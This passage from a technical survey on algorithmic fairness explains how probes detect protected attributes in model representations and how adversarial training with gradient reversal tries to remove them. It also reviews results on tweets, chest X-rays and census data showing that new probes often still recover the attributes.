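Balancing discards 1,200 of the 2,000 people here, and probing within each class leaves only 200 members of the smaller group. In both cases the auditor must retrain the probe. The best probe for the full population ignores the extra feature, so it would score 0.50 on the balanced sample and miss the leak.

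These checks identify the source of the leakage but don't invalidate the overall figure. A hospital that treats everyone with a positive diagnosis treats 80% of the men and 20% of the women. That is a parity gap of 0.60, all of which counts under statistical parity. The within-class figure is closer to what equalized odds measures.

Parikh and colleagues measured both quantities with five probes (a logistic regression, a set of decision trees and three neural networks) and reported the highest AUROC in each case. Before training, they removed half of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate, or from the women in the X-ray data, to strengthen or create a difference in base rates. The results below are for models trained without any attempt to remove the protected attribute.

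| Data | Everyone | Within a class |
|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Dutch census | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Adult census | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The label seems to account for much of the leakage only in Communities and Crime, which describes US communities and their racial composition. In the X-ray models it accounts for almost none, since the probes recover sex just as well among patients with the same diagnosis. The extra information may still be relevant to the task. Parikh and colleagues point out that two groups with the same diagnosis can differ in disease severity, and a good model would reflect that difference.

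### Leakage from labels and from outputs

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), an early study, compared a model's leakage with the leakage already present in its labels. It used two sets of photographs of people: COCO, where the labels are the objects in the picture, and imSitu, where they are activities such as cooking. One classifier tried to predict the person's gender from the true labels, and another from the outputs of an image model trained to predict those labels. The data for these classifiers had equal numbers of men and women, so chance accuracy was 50%.

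If a model makes mistakes at random, its predictions should reveal less about gender than the true labels do. For a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues added random errors to the labels until they were only as accurate as the model. They then repeated the analysis on smaller datasets in which each label occurred about equally often with men and with women.

| Accuracy in predicting gender (%) | COCO | COCO, balanced | imSitu | imSitu, balanced |
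|---|---|---|---|---|
| From true labels | 67.7 | 53.2 | 68.3 | 54.0 |
| From labels with random errors | 60.5 | 52.9 | 56.5 | 53.2 |
| From model outputs | 70.5 | 63.2 | 76.9 | 74.8 |

Balancing removed most of the leakage from the labels but much less of the leakage from the models. On imSitu, the model's outputs still revealed gender 74.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models use things in the pictures that nobody has labelled. If children appear more often with women, and also more often in cooking scenes, a model may use children as a sign of cooking even when equal numbers of men and women cook.

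The comparison probably overstates the models' contribution. The classifier that used the models' outputs received a real-valued score for every possible label, while the one that used the true labels received only yes or no. Scores carry more detail, so some of the difference may come from the format. But the result was fairly stable across probes. On COCO, probes with two or four layers scored between 70.5% and 71.0%, while a single-layer probe scored 68.8%. A four-layer probe trained on a quarter of the data scored 68.5%. Wang and colleagues treat these figures as lower limits on the true leakage.

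Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with text. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs predicted race with an accuracy of 0.335 from the original language model's summaries and 0.328 from doctors' summaries. Most of the leakage in the model's summaries therefore also exists in human writing. It rarely comes from explicit mentions of race, since fewer than 1% of the model's summaries named a racial group.

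Both accuracies are well above the 0.23 that a probe reached on the last-token vector. This is possible because the model also uses the hidden vectors of all the earlier tokens while it writes the summary. So even if a probe on the last-token vector did no better than chance, the summaries could still reveal the protected attribute.

### What medical image encoders reveal

Many medical classifiers now consist of a small head on a large, frozen pretrained encoder. Askari and Golnari audited three such encoders with linear probes, using chest X-rays of 15,000 patients from CheXpert, a public dataset, and measured the probes' performance by AUROC. None of the encoders had been trained to remove protected attributes.

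| Encoder | Pretraining data | Sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | biomedical images and text | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| DINOv2 | general images | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| RAD-DINO | chest X-rays | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Probes can predict a patient's sex almost perfectly from the vectors of DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder, so an encoder can leak this information without specialist medical training. RAD-DINO's figures may be somewhat inflated because its pretraining images included CheXpert. On a second X-ray dataset, the scores for predicting sex were 0.94 with BiomedCLIP and 1.00 with RAD-DINO.

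These probes pooled patients across all diagnoses, so differences in disease between groups could explain part of the lower figures for race and age. Such differences are unlikely to explain the figures for sex, given the within-class results of Parikh and colleagues on the same dataset.

### Decodable does not mean used

A successful probe shows that the attribute is decodable, meaning some classifier can recover it from the layer. It does not show that the model's own head uses the attribute, since a head can ignore the numbers that separate the groups. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a probe's accuracy as a measure of what someone with access to the vectors could infer, not as evidence that the model relies on race when it writes a summary.

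To find out whether a head uses the attribute, the auditor has to intervene. The direct way is to change only the information about the attribute in the saved vectors and run the same head again. If the decisions change, the head depended on something the auditor altered. Changing only the attribute is hard, because a feature that differs between old and young patients may also carry information about disease. The auditor can also train a new head on the altered vectors, which instead tests whether a head that never had the information would treat the groups more equally.

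Askari and Golnari erased the linearly decodable information about sex, race and age from the vectors of BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, and trained new diagnostic heads. They measured unfairness by the underdiagnosis gap, the difference between groups in how often the model classifies a sick patient as healthy. The gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 0.167 to 0.054 with BiomedCLIP, and from 0.136 to 0.101 with RAD-DINO. Diagnostic AUROC fell by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO.

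The gap between the sexes was close to zero before and after, even though sex was the easiest attribute to decode. Ranking the attributes by probe score would therefore have led the hospital to focus on the wrong one.

The result for age is good evidence that the erased information contributed to the gap, but it does not isolate the effect of age information, because Askari and Golnari removed all three attributes at once, along with any medical information that varied linearly with them. Their confidence intervals are also based on three training runs. Erasure did not help every group. For patients aged 80 and over, the BiomedCLIP gap went from −0.027 to +0.035.

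How much this distinction matters depends on who will use the vectors. If a data owner plans to share them, the risk is that recipients could decode the protected attribute. If only one fixed head will use them, the auditor can learn more by measuring that head's decisions directly. Lotfinia and colleagues did this for 117 chest X-ray classifiers at each of two hospitals. Within a hospital, no classifier was significantly worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in any racial group. But when every group had the same cutoff, false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The pattern appeared even with an encoder whose weights were random. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the cutoff for each group before retraining a model.

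## Training an encoder against an adversary

In adversarial training, each update moves the encoder's weights in a direction that makes the adversary less accurate, whereas an auditor's probe leaves the encoder unchanged. The usual implementation is a gradient reversal layer. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, still describes this layer as the foundational strategy, more than ten years after Edwards and Storkey brought adversarial training to fairness research.

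### Four networks and one loss

Edwards and Storkey's model has four neural networks:

- the encoder, which turns a person's record into Z;
- the task classifier, which predicts the true label from Z;
- the decoder, which reconstructs the record from Z;
- the adversary, which predicts A from Z.

Let T be the task classifier's loss, R the decoder's reconstruction error and C the adversary's cross-entropy. The symbol θ stands for all the weights of the encoder, task classifier and decoder, and φ for those of the adversary. Training then looks for

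min over θ, max over φ, of L(θ, φ) = T + μR − λC.

The adversary's weights φ affect only C, which enters L with a minus sign, so maximising L over φ makes the adversary as accurate as possible. Minimising L over θ lowers the task and reconstruction errors and raises the adversary's error. The nonnegative coefficients μ and λ set how much reconstruction and hiding the group matter relative to the task.

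A bank that only needs loan decisions can drop the decoder by setting μ to 0. A data owner who doesn't know what buyers will predict needs the decoder but can leave out T. Without the decoder, Madras and colleagues point out, training against the adversary removes everything irrelevant to the original label. They also give the decoder A as an extra input, so it can restore columns that differ between the groups without the encoder having to store the group in Z.

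### One round of training

Only the best possible adversary gives an upper limit on the parity gap, so ideally one would fully retrain the adversary after every change to the encoder. Edwards and Storkey consider this unrealistic and instead alternate single training steps for the adversary and the encoder. One round goes as follows.

1. Draw a small random batch of people, with their records, true labels and groups.
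2. Hold the encoder fixed and improve the adversary: φ ← φ − η∇C, with the gradient taken over φ.
3. Hold the adversary fixed and update the other three networks: θ ← θ − η∇(T + μR − λC), with the gradient taken over θ.
4. Start again with a new batch.

Here ∇ is the gradient, the list of slopes of a loss with respect to each weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Step 3 updates the task classifier using only T, the decoder using only R, and the encoder using all three terms.

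Edwards and Storkey update either the encoder or the adversary on each batch, while Madras and colleagues update both. After training, the data owner freezes the encoder and discards the adversary. Edwards and Storkey note that a solution of the minimax problem is a fixed point, so training that reaches it will stay there, but they do not prove that the procedure converges.

### Gradient reversal

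Most current implementations do both updates in one pass, using Ganin and Lempitsky's gradient reversal layer, which was introduced for domain adaptation. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes Z forward unchanged and multiplies the gradients flowing back to the encoder by −λ. A standard optimiser can then minimise T + C (plus μR, if there is a decoder), while the adversary's weights still receive the ordinary gradient of C.

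As an invented example, suppose the representation is a single number, z = w·x, with w = 0.5. One applicant, who is in group 1 and would repay, has x = 2, so z = 1. The task classifier estimates the applicant's probability of repaying as σ(z), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. The adversary estimates the probability that the applicant is in group 1 as σ(v·z), with v = 2.

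- The task classifier outputs σ(1) = 0.731. The slope of its loss with respect to z is 0.731 − 1 = −0.269, so a larger z would reduce the loss.
- The adversary outputs σ(2) = 0.881. The slope of its loss with respect to z is (0.881 − 1) × 2 = −0.238, so a larger z would help the adversary too.
- The adversary's own weight has a slope of (0.881 − 1) × 1 = −0.119. With a learning rate of 0.1, v rises from 2 to 2.012.
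- The reversal layer multiplies −0.238 by −λ. With λ = 2, the total slope at z is −0.269 + 0.477 = 0.208. Multiplying by x gives 0.416 for the encoder's weight, so w falls from 0.5 to 0.458.

The result of the step depends on λ.

| λ | New w | Probability of repayment | Probability of group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.554 | 0.752 | 0.903 |
| 0.5 | 0.530 | 0.743 | 0.894 |
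| 2 | 0.458 | 0.714 | 0.864 |

With λ = 0.5, the adversary becomes more confident because the task gradient outweighs the reversed one. With λ = 2, both the adversary and the task classifier become less confident. The two objectives conflict this directly only because z is a single number. If z is a longer vector, the encoder can often reduce group information in directions that the task classifier hardly uses.

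Papers differ on where they put λ. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, put it inside the gradient-reversal layer, where it affects only the encoder. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026), which trains a model to score job applicants, and *FedAU2* (2025), a method for recommender systems, reverse the gradient with a factor of −1 and multiply the adversary's whole loss by λ. With plain gradient descent, a small λ then slows the adversary's learning as well. The difference mostly disappears with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients.

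### Cross-entropy and groups of unequal size

Madras and colleagues use an artificial dataset to show how cross-entropy can be a misleading loss for the adversary. The representation in this example has two values, with the following shares of the population.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Z = 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The best adversary under cross-entropy gives group 1 a probability of 0.03 when Z = 0 and 0.40 when Z = 1. Both are below 0.5, so it predicts group 0 for everyone, which suggests a parity gap of 0. But 40% of group 1 and 3% of group 0 have Z = 1, so a lender could produce a gap of 0.37 by basing its decisions on Z alone. An adversary trained on a group-normalised loss, which averages the loss within each group first, learns to predict group 1 when Z = 1 and so detects this gap.

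The example somewhat overstates the problem, since the encoder's gradient comes from the adversary's probabilities, not its final predictions, and the probabilities do differ. But the signal is weak, because seeing Z lowers the adversary's cross-entropy by only 0.032 nats. If the two groups were equally large and the encoder treated them the same way, the reduction would be 0.115 nats, and the adversary would also correctly identify which value of Z is typical of group 1. So drawing equal numbers from each group for the adversary's batches solves much of the problem without a new loss. Beutel and colleagues found that such balancing made the adversary's effect much stronger and more consistent between runs, but somewhat reduced accuracy.

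An adversary trained with the group-normalised loss learns very slowly when it is badly wrong. If it gives a member of group 1 a probability q of being in group 1, the gradient is proportional to 1 − q under cross-entropy and to q(1 − q) under the group-normalised loss. At q = 0.01, these are 0.99 and 0.0099. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can be hard to optimise. It tended to give the best accuracy at small parity gaps on the Adult census data, but the improvements elsewhere were uneven, which they attribute to unstable training.

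### Watching the representation or the output

An adversary can also take the task classifier's output as input instead of the hidden layer. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) give the adversary only the classifier's score when the goal is statistical parity, and add the true label when the goal is equalized odds.

They also changed the update to avoid the problem that λ = 0.5 caused in the numerical example. They subtract from the task gradient its component along the adversary's gradient, and then subtract λ times the adversary's gradient itself. Suppose the task gradient is (2, 1), the adversary's is (1, 0) and λ is 0.25. Ordinary reversal gives (1.75, 1), and a step against this direction reduces the adversary's loss. The correction gives (−0.25, 1), and a step against it increases the adversary's loss while still reducing the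 task loss. A drawback is that the correction removes the shared component even when reducing the task loss would have increased the adversary's loss anyway.

Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which the inputs are the group r (0 or 1) and a measurement u that is on average one unit higher in group 1. Ordinary training produced a score based on 0.7u + 0.7r. Training against an adversary changed it to 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. Since u − r has the same distribution in both groups, so does the score. The classifier reaches parity by using r to cancel out u's role as a proxy for the group, so two people with the same measurement but different groups get different scores.

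Zhang and colleagues prove that the adversary gains no advantage from seeing the score once training converges, provided that the adversary's loss is convex in its own weights and concave in the classifier's. They concede that most neural networks do not meet these conditions. Even when the method works, it equalises the output of only one classifier, which is not enough for a data owner who sells the representation Z.

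*Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan, 2026) uses an adversary on the representation and adds the difference between the groups' average scores to the loss. On the Adult data, it reports an accuracy of 83.2% and a parity gap of 0.016, compared with 0.195 in the labels. The method did much worse on a set of US medical spending records, where its gap of 0.126 was slightly larger than the labels' 0.119. These results are averages over five of 50 configurations, the most accurate among those that met or came closest to fixed limits on the gap and on leakage, so a typical run may do worse. The leakage test used only the final scores, so it doesn't show what a buyer could recover from the representation.

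### Maximising uncertainty

For a member of group 1, the adversary's cross-entropy grows without limit as q approaches 0, so training the encoder to raise it pushes the encoder towards representations that make the adversary confidently wrong. Reversing the adversary's guesses would then reveal the group.

Some methods therefore train the encoder to make the adversary's predictions uncertain. Ekanayake and colleagues use the loss −log q − log(1 − q), which is lowest when the adversary's predicted probability q is 0.5. The adversary still trains on ordinary cross-entropy. A target of 0.5 suits groups of equal size. If one group has 1,000 members and the other 400, an adversary with no information about an applicant should output 0.29 for the smaller group, and this loss can keep pushing the encoder after the group information has been removed. Balanced batches avoid this problem too.

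*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) adapted the idea to attributes with many values. With 100 categories, a uniform target treats all confusions alike, though mixing up two kinds of tree is much easier than mixing up a tree and a truck. The paper's "focal entropy" assigns half of the target probability to the few most similar categories and half to the rest. Klein and Nabi tested it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The task was to predict the superclass while hiding the class.

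| Training method | Accuracy for the superclass | Probe's accuracy for the class |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary's cross-entropy (earlier work) | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Entropy | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Focal entropy | 0.82 | 0.16 |

Klein and Nabi compare the last column with chance, 0.01, but no useful representation could get that low, because someone who knows only the superclass can guess the class correctly one time in five. One fifth of 0.82 is 0.16, so the probe found little beyond what the task label reveals about the class.

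Their result for sex in the Adult data is harder to interpret. With only two groups, focal entropy is the same as ordinary entropy. The probe's accuracy was 0.62, but guessing "man" for everyone would score about 0.67. In a separate comparison on the same data, the parity gap was still 0.13.

### Several adversaries at once

A model can have one adversary for each protected attribute. *ROMPAR* (2026), a speech recognition system for Romanian-accented speakers, trains against three classifiers, for age, dialect and gender, each with a coefficient that changes during training. Its formula subtracts all three losses from the speech recognition loss. The minus signs must apply only to the encoder. Otherwise, training would also make the adversaries worse, and their failure would not show that the encoder had removed the attributes.

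Adversaries can also take their input from different layers. In theory one adversary is enough, because later layers cannot add group information that an earlier layer lacks, but real adversaries are imperfect and may find the information more easily at another layer. *MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) puts a classifier on every layer of a language model, without using protected labels. A detector at each layer first predicts whether the model will get an example right, without seeing the task label. The method treats examples with a high detector score, and all examples that the model gets wrong, as probably biased. The adversaries then learn to distinguish these examples from the rest, while gradient reversal trains the model to make that harder.

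Yin and colleagues measured the dependence between predictions and race with a divergence that is 0 under parity. When the language model BERT classified the sentiment of tweets, adversarial training reduced the divergence from 0.039 to 0.003 and accuracy from 0.771 to 0.766. Without detection at multiple layers, the divergence was 0.010. When BERT predicted occupations from biographies, the divergence between predictions and gender fell only from 0.149 to 0.099. These adversaries don't predict the protected attribute, so even a perfect one would not bound the parity gap.

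### How training fails

The task and reconstruction losses discourage the encoder from giving everyone the same useless representation, but a large enough λ can still make that solution the one with the lowest total loss. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (Knobbout, 2022) describes how a low coefficient can leave the group information in place and a high one can produce a constant encoder. An adversary at chance level therefore indicates success only if the task classifier or decoder still works.

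Training can also stall because the adversary is too good. In the numerical example, the gradient that reaches the encoder contains the factor 1 − q, which was 0.119. If the adversary gave the correct group a probability of 99.9%, the factor would be 0.001 and the encoder would hardly change. A weak adversary may produce a large gradient, but that gradient pushes the encoder away from features that have little to do with the group. Edwards and Storkey tried skipping the adversary's update when its accuracy was above about 90% and skipping the encoder's when that accuracy was below about 60%, and found that this sometimes helped.

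Knobbout replaced these thresholds with a sliding scale, called dampening. Its value is the adversary's gain in accuracy over always guessing the larger group, divided by the largest gain possible. If always guessing the larger group is right for 62.5% of a batch and the adversary is right for 85%, the value is 22.5/37.5 = 0.6. A value near 0 almost switches off the adversary's influence on the encoder, and a value near 1 almost stops the adversary's learning. Knobbout also stacked encoders, freezing each one after training and adding a new one on top.

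One test was to hide whether film reviews were positive or negative. The figures are the accuracy of a new neural-network probe over ten runs, where chance is 0.50.

| Training | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.81 |
| Standard, neural-network adversary | 0.69 ± 0.12 |
| Standard, logistic-regression adversary | 0.65 ± 0.13 |
| Dampening, one encoder | 0.61 ± 0.04 |
| Dampening, three stacked encoders | 0.53 ± 0.03 |

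The standard method's results vary widely between runs, and this matters as much as their average because one run may hide the attribute well and the next hardly at all. Dampening made the results more consistent, and much of the further reduction came from stacking. But dampening has the same difficulty with groups of unequal size. In the example from Madras and colleagues, the cross-entropy adversary does no better than guessing the larger group, so the value is 0 and the encoder is under no pressure to hide the attribute, although a lender could produce a gap of 0.37.

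Large coefficients also make training unstable. Suppose the encoder has one weight w and the adversary has one weight v, with a loss of λwv, whose solution is w = v = 0. If both weights update at the same time, as they do with gradient reversal, their distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + λ²η²) each round. With a learning rate η of 0.1, that is 0.5% per round for λ = 1 and 41% for λ = 10. If the weights update alternately, they circle the solution without settling. The curvature of real losses can damp this motion but isn't guaranteed to.

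Recent papers use several precautions. Yin and colleagues train for one epoch (one pass through the data) before adding the adversaries, and Klein and Nabi also begin without them. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) gives the adversary its own optimiser, with a learning rate five times the encoder's, so that it can keep up with the encoder. Ekanayake and colleagues adjust the three loss coefficients during training, aiming to raise the coefficient of the largest loss fastest. But they use an Adam-style update, and Adam's rescaling would give all three coefficients nearly equal steps if the losses stayed in proportion to one another.

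Adversarial training still requires trying many settings. Madras and colleagues saved their model every 50 epochs, trained seven new classifiers on each saved version and kept the version with the lowest median sum of error and unfairness. Edwards and Storkey found that raising the adversary's relative coefficient reduced the parity gap, but only up to a point.

### Early results on parity and accuracy

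Edwards and Storkey compared their method with the prototype clusters of Zemel and colleagues on two datasets. The first was the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute. The second was about 100,000 US hospital records of people with diabetes, where the task was to predict readmission and the protected attribute was whether the patient was white. They scored each model by its accuracy minus t times its parity gap, with t ranging from 0 to 3. At t = 1, for example, a model with an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.02 scores higher than one with an accuracy of 0.84 and a gap of 0.10.

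Each method ran with 100 random configurations on each of five data splits. The adversarial method had the higher average score at every t on both datasets. The difference was statistically significant for most values of t on Adult, and up to about t = 2 on the hospital data. The gaps were measured on the task classifier trained alongside the encoder, so the experiment doesn't show how fair a buyer's own classifier would be.

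Beutel and colleagues asked which people the adversary should train on. Training it on people with either label pushes the model towards parity, while training it only on people with a positive label pushes the model towards equal true positive rates, a criterion called equal opportunity. Their example is a filter for dangerous online content. If the adversary is trained to predict the topic of harmless posts only, the filter can still use slurs specific to one topic to detect dangerous posts.

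On the Adult dataset, a model without an adversary had an accuracy of 0.823 and a parity gap of 0.191. Training the adversary on high earners did most to equalise accuracy between men and women with high incomes, and training it on low earners did the same for those with low incomes. Training it on both groups improved every fairness measure.

Using both labels leads to parity only if the adversary's sample keeps each group's base rate. If the sample instead has equal numbers of people from every combination of group and label, half of each group would repay. The bank that approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default therefore approves 55% of each group in the sample. An adversary that sees only these decisions can do no better than chance, although the bank's parity gap among its real applicants is 0.14.

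The adversary needs few labels for the protected attribute. In most of Beutel and colleagues' experiments, training it on 500 people, or 1.5% of the training data, was enough for a clear effect. *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) trained the task classifier on 100,000 tweets and the adversary only on those with a label for the author's dialect, which stood in for race. Labels for 10% of the tweets gave about the same balance of accuracy and fairness as labels for all of them. With 1%, the method still reduced unfairness but lost more accuracy. The paper measured fairness by the gap in true positive rates, so the result may not hold for statistical parity.

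Madras and colleagues ran the first detailed test of the data owner's case. They trained an encoder on the health insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, with age (above or below 70) as the protected attribute. They used a decoder, no task classifier, and the equalized odds version of the adversary. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on Z for ten new tasks, each predicting whether a patient had made a claim for a particular condition. They measured unfairness as the sum of the differences in false positive and false negative rates between the age groups. The table gives the average over the ten tasks.

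| Input to the new classifier | Average unfairness |
|---|---|
| Original records | 0.26 |
| Representation trained without fairness | 0.24 |
| Representation trained with a fairness penalty on the output | 0.23 |
| Representation trained with an adversary on the output | 0.25 |
| Representation trained with an adversary on Z | 0.16 |

The adversary on Z gave the fairest result on seven of the ten tasks, with only slightly lower accuracy than the other representations. Fairness on the original output barely transferred to new tasks, which supports placing the adversary on the representation when other people will use that representation. But an average of 0.16 is far from zero, and the figure reached 0.44 on one task, predicting claims for a group of metabolic conditions.

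## What new probes recover after adversarial training

An adversary can end training at chance accuracy while a new probe still recovers the protected attribute from the same representation. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) showed this with tweets. It also noted that *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations* (Li, Baldwin and Cohn, 2018), which had the same aim, reported only the adversary's accuracy. Later experiments on faces, census records and X-rays found similar leakage, though the amount varies widely and a few methods nearly remove the attribute.

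### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg used two collections of tweets. The first comes from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets whose compilers inferred each author's likely race from location and wording. Dialect (African-American or Standard American English) therefore stands in for race. The second contains tweets by 436 people of known gender and age group, 18 to 34 or 35 and over. The tasks were to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis and whether it had mentioned another user. The researchers deleted the emojis and user names first. They also made every combination of group and task label equally common, so chance accuracy is 50% and knowing the task label doesn't help predict the group.

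One study trained an encoder with a gradient reversal layer and an adversary with one hidden layer of 300 units. It then froze the encoder, trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary on the same training tweets, and tested it on the same 10,000 development tweets. In the sentiment task, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy after 50 epochs, and the new probe with 56.0%. Neither a stronger classifier nor different data can explain the difference.

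The table gives all four experiments. For an adversary that scored below 50%, it lists the accuracy with the guesses reversed.

| Task and attribute | Probe, no adversary (%) | Adversary (%) | New probe (%) | Task accuracy, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 51.0 | 56.0 | 67.4, 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 53.9 | 63.1 | 81.2, 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 50.5 | 58.5 | 77.5, 75.6 |
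| Mention, age | 59.4 | 50.4 | 57.3 | 74.7, 72.5 |

Adversarial training removed some information about the protected attributes. In the sentiment task, it cut the probe's advantage over chance from 14.5 points to 6.0, a reduction of 59%. For gender, the reduction was only 16%.

Because the groups are equally large, these accuracies can be converted into parity gaps. The probe's 56.0% accuracy means that a classifier built on the cleaned vectors could have a gap of 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12, compared with 0.29 on the original vectors. The adversary's own accuracy would suggest a gap of 0.02. For race in the mention task, the probe's 63.1% corresponds to a gap of 0.26. With 10,000 test tweets, the sampling error is about ±1 percentage point in accuracy, or ±0.02 in the gap.

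The test was hard for the probe because it trained on the same tweets in which the encoder had learned to hide race. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the probe's accuracy in the sentiment task rose to 59.7%, a gap of 0.19. This figure is more relevant to a data owner, whose buyers will mostly receive vectors for people who were not in the encoder's training data. The encoder had not fully hidden race in its own training tweets either, since a probe trained on 90% of them recovered race from the other 10% with 62.2% accuracy.

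### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

An obvious remedy is to strengthen the adversary. Elazar and Goldberg tried hidden layers of 500 to 8,000 units, values of λ from 0.5 to 5, and two, three or five adversaries at once, each starting from different random weights. The table shows the new probe's accuracy with the best setting for each of these three changes.

| | Race, sentiment task (%) | Gender, mention task (%) | Age, mention task (%) |
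|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 64.5 | 60.1 | 59.4 |
| Standard adversary | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| Larger adversary | 56.2 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| Different λ | 56.8 | 54.9 | 53.2 |
| Several adversaries | 54.8 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

The lowest figures correspond to parity gaps of 0.10 for race, 0.08 for gender and 0.06 for age. These gaps are probably a little too low, because each is the best of 14 settings on the same development tweets.

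No setting worked best for all three attributes, and stronger adversarial training sometimes made an attribute easier to recover. With 5,000 hidden units, the new probe predicted age with 60.2% accuracy, slightly higher than with no adversary. Raising λ to 3 increased the accuracy for race to 60.2%. At λ = 5 the sentiment classifier never got above chance, and the main task also failed to train with ten simultaneous adversaries. Restarting the adversary at intervals, giving it more layers and combining the remedies did not help either.

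The results were worse when group and task label were correlated, as they are whenever base rates differ. Elazar and Goldberg made a dataset in which each dialect was much more common in one sentiment class than in the other. They trained and tested the probes on balanced data, so a probe could not succeed by detecting sentiment alone. Probes recovered race with 73.5% accuracy when no adversary was used and 60.6% with the standard adversary. With larger adversaries, accuracy was between 63.8% and 69.4%. Using five adversaries lowered accuracy the most, to 58.6%, but using two only lowered it to 70.8%.

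### Whether the probes work on new people

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, questioned whether the original probes had found anything general. The training and development tweets were random samples from one collection with only 436 authors, so a probe might succeed by picking up habits of particular people or topics peculiar to that collection.

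They reran the gender and age experiments and set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. They also applied the probes to text from other sources without retraining the probes.

| Test data | Age, no adversary (%) | Age, adversary (%) | Gender, no adversary (%) | Gender, adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New authors, same collection | 67.9 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 53.7 |
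| 100 other Twitter users | – | – | 50.9 | 52.6 |
| Another set of tweets | – | – | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Blogs | 50.6 | 55.1 | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 49.3 |
| Other social media | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 48.3 |

Most probe results on text from outside the original collection are close to chance. Twenty-eight volunteers could not reliably tell men from women by reading the tweets that the probes had classified most confidently. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the probes relied on accidental patterns in one sample, and that these patterns would not bias the model's decisions on new text.

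The evidence supports this only in part. For new authors in the original collection, the probes still scored significantly above chance by the paper's test, with accuracies that correspond to parity gaps of about 0.07. That result is uncertain because the collection has several hundred tweets per author. A sample of 10,000 tweets therefore comes from only a few dozen people, and a few unusual writers could shift the accuracy by several points.

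The tests on blogs and reviews used probes trained on tweets, but a buyer with hotel reviews would train a probe on hotel reviews. The failure of the tweet-trained probes shows that the patterns differ between tweets and reviews, but it doesn't assure a data owner that gender is unrecoverable, because a buyer's probe might find other patterns in the reviews. Probes for the encoder trained without an adversary failed in the same way, so these tests also provide little evidence about what adversarial training removed.

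Barrett and colleagues did not rerun the race experiments, where the 59.7% on unseen tweets is the strongest evidence of leakage. That corpus has 2.8 million users, so few of the sampled tweets are likely to share an author, and memorising individuals is an unlikely explanation. The compilers also used wording to assign the group, so the link between the two is not an accident of the sample. This makes the leak more credible, though strictly it is a leak of dialect rather than race. The reply therefore weakens the findings on gender and age considerably but leaves the one on race intact. Barrett and colleagues call their results "orthogonal" to the original paper's main contribution, showing that adversarial training sometimes fails.

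### Faces, scenes and health records

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, repeated the comparison on seven datasets of images, text and medical records. They also gave the probe the same architecture as the adversary, with two hidden layers. Most of their attributes have many possible values, and some, such as the type of scene in a photograph, are not personal characteristics. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value.

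| Task | Hidden attribute | Baseline (%) | Probe, no adversary (%) | Probe, adversary (%) | Task accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality risk from health records | Age, in nine ranges | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 4.2 |
| Gender from faces (UTKFace) | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 0.2 |
| Gender from faces (FaceScrub) | Identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 0.9 |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 0.6 |
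| Age from tweets | Author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | 18.3 |
| Score from Yelp reviews | Author | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 1.0 |
| Identity from photographs | Whether two faces share a photograph | 68.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 25.3 |

The health records are the most discouraging case, because the model lost four points of accuracy on its main task while the probe lost almost none. The probe's accuracy fell close to the baseline only in the last row, where the model lost a third of its accuracy on the main task. These figures don't convert into parity gaps, because the attributes have groups of unequal size and most have more than two groups.

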